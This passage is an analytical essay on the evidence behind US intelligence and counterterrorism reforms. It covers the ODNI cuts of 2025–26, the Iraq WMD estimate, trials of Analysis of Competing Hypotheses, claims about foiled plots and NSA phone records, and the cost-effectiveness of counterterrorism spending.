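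The committee also credits the reforms with helping to prevent another attack on the scale of 2001, and it quotes the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman, who called this "a towering achievement". The absence of such an attack is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Suppose the yearly chance would have been 4% without the reforms and is 2% with them. The probability of no attack in the 22 years since 2004 is then about 41% without them and 64% with them, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 to 1 in favour of the reforms. There was also no such attack in the three years before the Act, and airlines had already strengthened cockpit doors. The committee concedes that luck, alert citizens and foreign partners deserve part of the credit.

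### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The commission had pictured a staff of several hundred for the director. By early 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) employed nearly 2,000 people. That August the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan to cut the staff to about 1,300, which her office expected to save around $700 million a year, as CBS News reported. 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reports that the plan dissolved three centres, one for foreign influence, one for weapons proliferation and biological threats, and one for cyber threats, and moved their functions elsewhere in the office. The NCTC remained and took on drug trafficking as well.

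Gabbard left in June 2026. Bill Pulte, a federal mortgage regulator with no background in national security, became acting director and dismissed more people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reported that by late July the office was little more than half its January 2025 size. Days later, according to DiMolfetta's *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026), Pulte announced a fifth round of terminations and a 30% reduction without disclosing how many employees were affected. Officials said the NCTC had largely escaped the cuts. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the joint estimates whose absence the commission had criticised, lost about 20 people, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe.

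No published evaluation appears to have guided these decisions. Gabbard carried out an internal review, and her office argued that some of its centres duplicated work done elsewhere, a claim others could check. She also accused two units she closed of "injecting partisan priorities" into intelligence, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). But nobody has released measurements of what the centres contributed, or of how quickly warnings reached the right agency before and after the cuts. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked on intelligence programmes in Trump's White House until 2025, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the administration had offered no vision for the office beyond making it smaller.

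Many people on both sides agreed that the office had grown too large. MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* notes that Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed a cap of 650 full-time staff. It adds that senior Democrats accepted some reductions but objected to an acting director making large ones without consulting Congress. The House committee's review, which might have informed the argument, came out on 31 August, about a month after Pulte's fifth round of layoffs. By then Jay Clayton had taken over as director. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) summarises a New York Times report in which unnamed sources say Clayton has fired several officials, cancelled some of his predecessors' projects and wants the office to return to its traditional work, which includes coordinating the country's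 18 intelligence agencies. At his confirmation hearing Clayton would not commit to restoring the three centres.

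## The Iraq weapons estimate and structured analytic techniques

The 2004 Act's standards for analysts came mainly from the intelligence failure over Iraq. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A US-led coalition invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and no nuclear programme. Analysts rarely get such clear feedback, but it did not show why they had been wrong or whether another way of reasoning would have helped.

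### What the agencies judged

In September 2002, during the debate about going to war, senators asked the intelligence agencies for a joint estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies finished it within weeks. They had never written one devoted to that subject before, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report.

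In the estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002), the agencies admitted that they had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile, but put it at probably 100 to 500 metric tons. They wrote that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear one. They also had high confidence that they were missing parts of the programmes, and blamed Iraqi concealment for the gaps in their information.

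The public received an unclassified version the same month. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the classified wording that this version left out. The Senate committee later criticised the agencies for removing caveats from the public version.

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended mostly on aluminium tubes. In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of them, made from a high-strength alloy. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes suited centrifuges poorly and were more likely to be casings for an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq already made. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy experts, but most other agencies sided with the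 CIA.

President Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong, and its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) reconstructs the dispute. The tubes had the same alloy and dimensions as those Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996 as rocket parts. The Army's specialists in conventional weapons told their colleagues that the tubes would make poor rocket casings, but their two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. Iraq had copied the rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The CIA rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

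Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and CIA and Army analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would probably have said the same thing if the tubes were for centrifuges, so the statement was weak evidence either way, but the analysts counted it as evidence for centrifuges. The WMD Commission thought they had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets best explained the purchases. It was puzzling that Iraq had asked for tighter tolerances than its earlier rockets needed. The Survey Group attributed this largely to engineers who feared their superiors and hoped tighter specifications would make the rockets more accurate. Despite this puzzle, the WMD Commission thought the question was mainly technical and that the agencies could have answered it before the war.

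### Curveball

The judgement about biological weapons relied mainly on an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who made up his account of mobile weapons factories. The Pentagon service that circulated his reports did not try to check whether he was reliable. Analysts discounted early signs of trouble, which they took to mean that he was unstable rather than dishonest.

More serious doubts emerged within the CIA after the estimate came out. Nobody passed them on to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was trying to remove weak claims from his February 2003 speech to the United Nations. The Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports a CIA officer's claim to have warned George Tenet, the agency's director, by telephone. Tenet and his deputy told the WMD Commission that they did not recall any such warning.

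The commissioners noticed a related problem in the president's daily briefings. A run of articles on one topic gave the impression of growing confirmation even when they all came from the same source and so did not corroborate each other.

The two failures need different remedies. Analysts misjudged the available facts about the tubes. Curveball's reports were false, so even an analyst who reasoned perfectly from them would have reached the wrong conclusion unless somebody checked the source and passed on the doubts about him.

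### Whether better analysis would have changed the answer

The Senate committee concluded in July 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. It blamed groupthink and criticised the agencies for not using their existing procedures for challenging assumptions. Lord Butler's British review, published the same month, found that officials had relied on the intelligence more than it justified. Butler also warned of overcorrection, because analysts had underestimated Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

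The WMD Commission gave the fullest account of how this happened. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991 and had obstructed inspectors afterwards, so it was reasonable to suspect that it still had weapons. Over the years this suspicion hardened until analysts were in effect demanding proof that Iraq did not have them. They had correctly concluded from the 1991 discovery that Iraq was good at hiding things. Like many lessons from a single event, this one misled them later, because they came to see finding nothing as further evidence of hiding.

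The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the inquiries had been too quick to infer bad reasoning from a bad result. He accepted that the analysts had made mistakes, but argued that better analysis would have lowered their confidence rather than reversed their conclusion. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 4 to 1 that Iraq has restarted its nuclear programme, based on its past conduct. If the analyst thinks the tubes make a restart five times more likely in odds terms, the odds become 20 to 1, or about 95%. If the analyst instead realises that the tubes are for rockets and gives them no weight, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, which is better reasoned but still favours the wrong conclusion.

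The dissenters' record supports Jervis. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still agreed that the nuclear programme had restarted, partly because of reports about uranium from Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. The State Department's bureau, the most sceptical, found no compelling case for a full nuclear weapons effort but believed that Iraq was pursuing at least a limited one. The WMD Commission came close to Jervis's view when it wrote that an estimate resting openly on Iraq's past conduct would still have been wrong but "far more defensible".

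It is hard to say whether a less confident estimate would have affected the decision to invade. The WMD Commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that this left the commission without enough basis for its advice. The commissioners wanted policymakers to push analysts harder, but the original problem might have been that the White House pushed too hard. Analysts assured the commissioners that political pressure had not changed their judgements. The Energy Department analyst who helped negotiate the estimate also denied any pressure, but admitted that the department had not wanted to say just before a war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its nuclear programme.

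The commissioners avoided a common fault of inquiries, studying only failures, by also looking at Libya, where the agencies had judged the nuclear and chemical programmes correctly. By March 2005 the CIA's analysts accepted that the tubes had probably been for rockets, but the agency had still not published a reassessment.

### How structured techniques spread

A structured analytic technique (SAT) is a written step-by-step procedure meant to help analysts avoid common reasoning errors. Richards Heuer and Jack Davis, two CIA veterans, had promoted SATs for years as optional aids. The 2004 Act required agencies to use "alternative analysis", then the usual name for SATs, and the techniques became a standard part of training. Britain made similar changes after Butler's review.

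*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a RAND report, found that by the mid-2010s American agencies used the techniques widely but had made little effort to find out whether they worked. The Defense Intelligence Agency was training all its new analysts in four of them, and the Marine Corps had worked with RAND on a set of 28 for the battlefield. In one common technique, the key assumptions check, analysts write down what they are taking for granted and ask what would follow if it were false. An analyst who did this in 2002 would have had to write down the assumption that Iraq had kept its weapons.

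Agencies adopted most SATs because the techniques seemed like they should work. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson called this face validity. A technique has it if it addresses a known fault in human thinking and seems to succeed, which gives analysts some reason to use it. Doctors once had equally plausible reasons for using many treatments that later failed in trials.

### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

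Heuer designed his best-known technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. Analysts list every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and every item of evidence down the side. They rate how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 for highly inconsistent to +2 for highly consistent, and drop items that fit all the hypotheses equally well. They then add up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. They also check how far the conclusion depends on a few key items and list future events that would change it.

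ACH's most distinctive rule is to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. Heuer took the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute a universal law but never prove it. For example, one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But intelligence analysts mostly ask about particular cases, such as whether Iraq is building centrifuges, and a single item of evidence can rarely refute such a claim. Supporting evidence is also informative in these cases, so analysts who follow ACH's rule lose information by ignoring it.

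Suppose four independent items of evidence are each four times as likely if A is true as if B is true, and a fifth is four times as likely if B is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, tells the analyst to multiply these ratios. The result is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 64 to 1 in favour of A. If A and B were equally likely at the start, A now has a probability of about 98%. An analyst using ACH might rate the same evidence like this:

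| Evidence | Likelihood ratio, A to B | ACH rating for A | ACH rating for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 4, each | 4 to 1 | +2 | 0 |
| Item 5 | 1 to 4 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 64 to 1 | −2 | −1 |

ACH does not count the positive ratings, so A scores −2, B scores −1, and B ranks first. This result depends on the analyst rating the first four items neutral for B. Another analyst might rate each of them −1, which would lower B's total to −5 and put A first. ACH does not define "consistent" precisely enough to determine which analyst is right. It also gives no guidance on base rates, meaning how common each possibility was before any evidence came in.

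### Fifty analysts and four tribes

To find out whether a technique improves accuracy, researchers need problems with known correct answers. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, built such a problem for 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. They picked 25 at random, gave them half a day of training in ACH and told them to use it. The other 25 worked however they liked.

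The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts also learned twelve of the man's traits, such as his language and whether he had a job, and how common each trait was in each tribe. If the traits are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda, the tribe with 30% of the population, and a 31% chance that he belonged to the largest tribe.

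Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose the Conda, and so did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six in each group. Only three analysts using ACH took account of the sizes of the tribes, compared with thirteen of those working without it. The base rates mattered in this problem, and training in a technique that doesn't mention them seems to have led analysts to ignore them.

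ACH did change how analysts worked. Twenty of the 25 trained analysts considered which items of evidence best distinguished between the tribes, compared with eight of the untrained analysts. Fifteen checked how sensitive their conclusion was to their assumptions, compared with one of the untrained analysts. But only five followed the rule of counting only contrary evidence. Most added up the evidence on both sides, as the untrained analysts did, and they were right to do so because Bayes' rule also counts supporting evidence.

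The experiment is therefore a better test of telling analysts to use ACH than of ACH done exactly as Heuer intended. It was also small, so the difference between 36% and 33% correct is compatible with ACH raising or lowering success by about 25 percentage points. These results give an agency no reason to make ACH compulsory, though they don't establish that it is useless.

### What statistics did for the same answers

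The researchers also asked the same 50 people how likely the man was to belong to each of the four tribes, and analysed those answers separately. Because it used the same people, this second analysis doesn't independently confirm the first, but it adds a comparison with statistical methods. The man belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. Their sum averaged 154% without ACH and 177% with it. The typical error for each probability was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

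The one clear benefit of ACH was that trained analysts were much better at rating how informative each fact was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 for the other analysts. Yet trained analysts who rated the facts well were no more accurate about the tribe.

The researchers then adjusted the probabilities so that each person's answers added up to 100%. For example, if an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the method subtracts five points from each answer. This cut the average error across all 50 people from 23 points to 15. Averaging everyone's adjusted answers cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging the answers of just two or three people was enough to get most of the gain from averaging.

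These gains look less impressive beside some simple alternatives. Answering 25% for every tribe would have given an average error of 13.5 points, slightly better than the typical analyst after adjustment. Copying the population shares would have given an error of 9.5 points, almost matching the average of all 50 analysts, though it would have named the wrong tribe as most likely. Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, but it improved the ranking of the tribes only for the real analysts, so they had some knowledge to pool. The statistical methods are easy to apply and repaired an obvious fault, but telling analysts to start from the base rates might have done as much.

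### Other trials

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) gave 24 people evidence that first favoured one hypothesis and later went against it. ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of intelligence work but not among experienced analysts, who showed less bias to begin with. RAND's researchers appear to list this experiment as a 2004 study by the Mitre Corporation, so it too should count only once. RAND's researchers also describe a pair of experiments, published in 2000, with analysts at American military commands. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and made little difference in the other.

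The most favourable review, Stephen Coulthart's dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, sampled a body of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. Critics reply that the trials of ACH were small, often lacked a proper control group and seldom measured accuracy. Coulthart also found that weighing evidence mattered more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which supports ACH's use of a table but counts against its scoring rule.

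Coulthart also surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, and a third of them said they never used SATs. Analysts with more training and a higher opinion of the techniques used them more. Time pressure made no detectable difference to use, although almost everyone RAND interviewed mentioned analysts' complaints that SATs take too long.

Later experiments tested parts of ACH separately. In one, 191 law students judged a suspect's guilt. Those who had learned ACH looked for contrary evidence no more often than those who had only read about cognitive bias, and both groups already favoured questions that might clear the suspect. In another, 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets worked through problems without being told to use ACH's scoring rule. About two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, and only a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone. Confirmation bias, which ACH is meant to correct, may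 be less common among analysts than ACH's designers assumed.

ACH's table puts the hypotheses in columns, which may not help either. In a study of 161 students and staff at a British university, people who saw the hypotheses in rows relied less on supporting evidence alone than people who saw them in columns or in plain text.

Researchers funded by the American intelligence agencies' research arm built TRACE, an online tool that supports reasoning without a fixed order of steps. In one trial with online volunteers who had university degrees, those using TRACE reasoned better than those using a conventional SAT or no aid. But the researchers were testing their own tool, and they graded the quality of the reasoning rather than whether the conclusions were right.

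By 2024 reviewers could find only six experiments on ACH, very few for a technique that governments have taught their analysts for so long. They concluded that the technique as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgement and may harm it, though parts of it might help. They advised agencies not to make it compulsory. One of the reviewers had worked on the British experiment, so the review was not entirely independent.

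### What defenders say

Defenders of SATs say accuracy is the wrong test. Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that the quality of the analysis is a better measure, because it is hard to say whether a probability estimate was accurate. SATs are supposed to make reasoning visible so that colleagues and policymakers can see where they disagree. Philip Tetlock found in two experiments that writing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate, but Heuer and Pherson answer that agencies write scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict one.

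Artner and colleagues at RAND tried to judge SATs by something like this standard. They read 63 intelligence reports and found signs of SATs in 18: 6 of 29 from the CIA, 4 of 14 from the National Intelligence Council, and 8 of 20 from a mixed sample. The reports that used SATs covered a wider range of possible outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. A wider range is useful to a policymaker, but the comparison is partly circular, because many of the 18 used scenarios, and a scenario exercise consists of listing several outcomes. Analysts with more time or patience may also be more likely to choose SATs. The researchers did not check which reports turned out to be right.

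The British experiment also raises doubt about whether ACH makes analysts' reasoning transparent. Only 16 of the 25 analysts using ACH reached a final conclusion that matched their own table, whereas all 16 untrained analysts whose working the researchers could check reached a conclusion that matched it. If analysts don't follow the reasoning they write down, the table will mislead readers about how they reached their answer. In the Iraq case, readers of the full estimate could already see the dispute about the tubes because the State Department's bureau had set out its objections in the text.

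Defenders also object that a puzzle with four known answers and exact percentages is nothing like real intelligence work. Dhami and colleagues accept the difference, but see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a harder one, where evidence is incomplete, ambiguous and sometimes deliberately false. This answers only part of the objection, because they gave every analyst the full list of hypotheses and so could not test whether ACH helps people think of one they would have missed. In 2002, analysts neglected the hypothesis that Iraq had given up its weapons but was still behaving as if it had something to hide.

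Forecasts from real intelligence work can also be checked against what happened, though this takes longer. Researchers who scored strategic forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the forecasts were underconfident, and that making the probabilities more extreme removed much of the error. The Iraq estimate was overconfident, so if the techniques adopted because of it make analysts more hesitant, they could make routine forecasts worse. An agency could test this by randomly assigning some teams to use SATs and scoring every team's forecasts. But in their 2014 interviews, Artner and colleagues found no agency that routinely measured even how often its analysts used the techniques.

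## Foiled plots as evidence that counterterrorism works

Governments often defend their counterterrorism policies by listing the plots they have stopped. A foiled plot is usually better evidence than a year without an attack, because investigators can work out what stopped the plot. But we can learn little from the total unless we also know what the plotters could have done and how many other plots there were.

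### What goes into a count

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) lists 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010, 121 of them after 11 September 2001. *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill, 2011), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counts only 39 over nearly the same post-9/11 period. Much of the gap presumably comes from the counting rules, since Dahl includes plots against Americans abroad, plots that the plotters gave up, and bombs that failed to go off. The Heritage report gives most of the credit for the foiled plots to the Bush administration's policies.

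Some of the people in these counts were not close to carrying out an attack. The "Lackawanna Six", a group of Yemeni-Americans from near Buffalo, New York, trained at an al-Qaeda camp in 2001. The FBI arrested them in 2002 after one of them sent an email about a "very huge" meal, and President Bush told Congress that the government had broken an al-Qaeda cell. Investigators found no firm evidence that the men intended an attack.

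Stings are harder to judge. In 2006 a shop employee in New Jersey reported a customer's video of men firing weapons and chanting. The FBI placed two informants among the men, watched them for 15 months, and arrested them when two of them tried to buy machine guns from an informant. A court convicted five of the men of conspiring to kill soldiers at the Fort Dix army base. The verdict shows that they agreed to an attack, but nobody can know whether they would have obtained the guns or gone through with it without the FBI's involvement.

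No one knows the total number of plots either. Suppose terrorists start 100 serious plots in one decade, and the police foil 60 while the rest succeed. In the next decade, terrorists start 40 and the police foil 36. The count of foiled plots has fallen by 40%, even though the police now stop 90% of plots instead of 60% and successful attacks have fallen from 40 to 4. If the police also run 30 stings against people who would never have acted on their own, the count rises to 66, even though the stings prevent no attacks.

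### The claim of 54 plots

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about two surveillance programmes. In one, the NSA relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, which showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In the other, it used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect the contents of calls and emails of foreigners abroad.

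Two weeks later President Obama said that the information had averted at least 50 threats. ProPublica's *Claim on Attacks Thwarted by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traced how this claim spread. MPR News' *NSA director defends surveillance, says Wall Street plot foiled* (2013) reported testimony by the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, and the FBI's deputy director, Sean Joyce, about plots against the New York subway, the New York Stock Exchange and a Danish newspaper. The claimed total soon became 54. According to ProPublica, a slide at one of Alexander's talks read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED", but in the talk he described 42 plots and 12 cases of material support for terrorism, which can mean sending money.

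In October Senator Patrick Leahy asked Alexander whether he agreed that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States. Alexander said yes, according to a transcript on the blog emptywheel. Leahy had seen the full list, and a journalist on WNYC Studios' *Not All Plots, Not All Thwarted* reported that the senator also said surveillance had not played a significant role in all of the cases.

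The most thorough check was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board is an independent agency with access to classified files. Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the phone records, and the board examined what the records had contributed to each. Some cases belong in more than one row:

| What the phone records did | Cases |
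|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about a known suspect or plot | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Supplied leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Contributed directly to the disruption of a plot | 0 |

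The subway plot shows how a case could get onto the list. In September 2009 the NSA intercepted emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan from someone asking how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York, where he learned that he was under surveillance and abandoned the attack. The phone records later supplied a number for one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about. Monitoring one foreign suspect's email had uncovered the plot, but officials gave a single total for both programmes, so the phone records were credited too.

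The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, whose phone number the NSA linked indirectly to a Somali terrorist group. He and three others were convicted of sending the group money, not of planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and his number had come up in other open investigations, so the board thought agents might well have found him anyway.

Officials also argued that the programme could have prevented the September 2001 attacks by revealing that the hijacker Khalid al Mihdhar was phoning an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The board replied that the NSA already knew the safe house's number and that the government could have asked phone companies for only the records of calls to that number.

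Two of the five board members dissented. One, Rachel Brand, objected that a preventive programme could be worth keeping even if it had not yet stopped an attack, since it might prove its value only when the next large plot came. This is a reasonable argument for insurance, but it makes the programme very hard to prove useless. The majority pointed out that the phone records had given no warning of Zazi's plot, the Christmas Day airliner bomb of 2009 or the Times Square car bomb of 2010. If the programme had an independent, even chance of detecting each of these, it would miss all three one time in eight, so the misses count against it but don't rule out future value. Brand also wanted the government to conduct regular formal reassessments of the programme, which would have helped.

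Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 because of doubts about its value, concern for privacy and an appeals court's ruling that it was unlawful. Phone companies then kept the records and the NSA requested particular ones, until it gave up that system too in 2019. In 2020 the court that heard Moalin's appeal wrote that if officials had given the impression that the phone records were important to his case, that impression was inconsistent with the classified record.

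### Informants and tips

The board asked whether one programme had made a difference, while Dahl asked which kinds of intelligence stop plots in general. Outside action, mostly by police and intelligence agencies, stopped 128 of the 176 plots he studied, including 89 domestic ones. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of those 89. Intercepted communications helped in 11, chance encounters with the police in 8 and the interrogation of detainees in 7.

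Dahl concluded that agencies usually stop plots by getting precise information about particular people, and that the common advice to "connect the dots" of existing intelligence is mistaken. He had made the same argument in the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), which compared foiled plots with successful attacks. In 1993 Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center. A few months later the agencies that had missed this attack, which had not been reorganised since, stopped another group from bombing the United Nations headquarters and two tunnels, because the FBI had an informant among the plotters. Dahl thinks the first attack pushed the agencies to look for similar groups and made senior officials more willing to listen.

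That comparison is a good reason to doubt that new offices and directors were the main thing missing in 2001, but it is only one pair of cases. The larger data set contains no successful attacks, as Dahl acknowledges. If informants were also present in three-quarters of the plots that succeeded, the figure of 66 out of 89 would not be evidence of their value. The public record probably also overstates the role of informants, since they often testify in court while agencies try to keep interceptions secret. Tips may also catch mainly careless plotters, such as men who take a video of their weapons training to a shop. And in Mihdhar's case, the CIA had precise information about a particular person but failed to pass it on.

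Later work has widened the data. Dahl, in *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security*, documents 230 unsuccessful attacks or plots in the United States since September 2001, only 28 of them directed by foreign terrorist organisations. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* describes a project covering 435 jihadist plots in America and allied countries between 1993 and 2017. The project includes successful attacks, so researchers can check whether the features they find in foiled plots are missing from successful ones.

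### Twenty thousand publications, seven evaluations

A better test of a policy is to compare attacks with and without it. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, looked for every study that had done this. They found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, of which 354 hinted at an evaluation. Of those they could obtain, 80 seemed to contain some form of evaluation, and 21 at least minimally tested whether a policy was connected to an outcome. Ten used a moderately rigorous method, but three of these were medical studies on subjects such as smallpox vaccination, leaving seven.

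Even these seven studies were not independent tests. The economists Walter Enders, Todd Sandler and Jon Cauley wrote four of them in various combinations, and five of the seven used versions of the same chronology of attacks.

The policy they studied most was airport security. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and an early study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings afterwards. Enders suspected that the detectors had also affected other types of attack. As he explains in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, if one type of attack becomes harder to carry out, rational terrorists will switch to similar types.

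To test this, Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. In simplified form, their equation for hijackings is:

hijackings = constant + effects of recent attacks of every kind + c × D

D is 0 before the metal detectors and 1 afterwards, so c measures the immediate change in hijackings per quarter. Every other kind of attack has its own equation and its own c. Each equation also includes recent attacks of every kind, so the model can detect kinds of attack that tend to rise together or replace each other. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations. A count of prevented hijackings would leave out those increases.

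Lum and colleagues pooled the findings on airport security from all the studies. Hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period, usually a quarter, while other attacks rose by about 6.8. Across all the findings, events fell by an average of 0.96, with a 95% range from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 1.0, so the researchers could not tell whether attacks overall had risen or fallen.

This is fairly strong evidence that hijackings fell, and weaker evidence that the detectors caused the rise in other attacks. The variable D also picks up any other lasting change around 1973, such as the agreement on hijackers that the United States and Cuba signed that February, and other forms of terrorism might have grown anyway. The totals count all events equally, although a hijacking can endanger hundreds of people and a kidnapping perhaps one. The detectors could therefore have saved many lives even if the number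 of attacks stayed the same.

Among the other policies studied, fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats had no detectable overall effect, and attacks increased for a while after the United States bombed Libya in 1986. There were too few studies to show that counterterrorism fails in general, and Lum and colleagues concluded that nobody knew whether most of it worked.

Economists have since made substitution a standard part of their theories. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes models in which a government chooses its defences first and terrorists then decide how to attack. Such models can predict where attacks might move, but measuring how many actually move requires data on real attacks.

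### How many attacks would justify the cost

A policy can prevent attacks and still cost more than the harm it prevents. John Mueller and Mark Stewart use a break-even formula:

attacks that must be prevented = cost ÷ loss per attack

Mueller and Stewart, in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, put the increase in yearly American spending on domestic counterterrorism since 2001 at $75 billion. If a car bomb in a busy street would cause $100 million in losses, the extra spending has to prevent 750 such attacks a year to break even. The Independent Institute cites Mueller and Stewart's own figure of 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the failed Times Square bombing. This figure is higher because they also assume a certain level of effectiveness for the security. For example, if the extra measures stop 45% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, there must be 1,667 such attacks a year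 for the measures to prevent 750.

After September 2001, Dahl's list contains about 13 unsuccessful plots per year, so foiled plots of this size fall far short of justifying the expense. Defenders of the spending can reply that the list omits deterrence. An attack that nobody planned because it looked too difficult was also prevented, and it belongs in the formula even though it can't be counted. But Enders and Sandler's results suggest that some of those deterred may have attacked something else instead.

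Another reply is that the loss should include fear, which can damage an economy far from the explosion. Including it would raise the loss per attack, though an article for Nieman Watchdog expresses doubt that another attack like those of 2001 would cause such an extreme economic reaction. Fear also adds to the cost side. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* lists some 2,300 deaths by the end of 2003 among the costs missing from the spending total. It links them to fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra screening, presumably because people drove instead.

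The reply that changes the calculation most is that counterterrorism may prevent catastrophic attacks. If an attack on the scale of September 2001 costs $200 billion, the extra spending is justified if it prevents one every 2.7 years. If a nuclear bomb in a city would cost $5 trillion, preventing one every 67 years is enough to justify it. No terrorist group has ever carried out a nuclear attack, so anyone who defends the spending this way has to guess how likely one would be without the spending, much as strategists have to guess how likely nuclear war would have been without deterrence.

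## Red teams and covert tests in security

Security agencies can test a defence by sending a red team to attack it, without waiting for terrorists to try. Suppose an official doesn't know whether a checkpoint stops 90% of hidden weapons or only 50%. Years may pass without a real attempt, but undercover testers can make ten attempts in a week. If five get through and the attempts are independent, the result favours the 50% figure by about 165 to 1, which is 0.5^10 ÷ (0.9^5 × 0.1^5). In the earlier example, eighty years without a disaster favoured one policy over the other by only 2.25 to 1.

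Such a test measures how well a defence works against the attacks the testers try. It can't show how often anyone will attack, or whether a real attacker would try something the testers didn't think of. Other red teams challenge a judgement, such as the conclusion that a wanted man is living in a particular house. They produce an argument instead of a pass or fail, and officials have to decide how much weight to give it.

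### The FAA's red team

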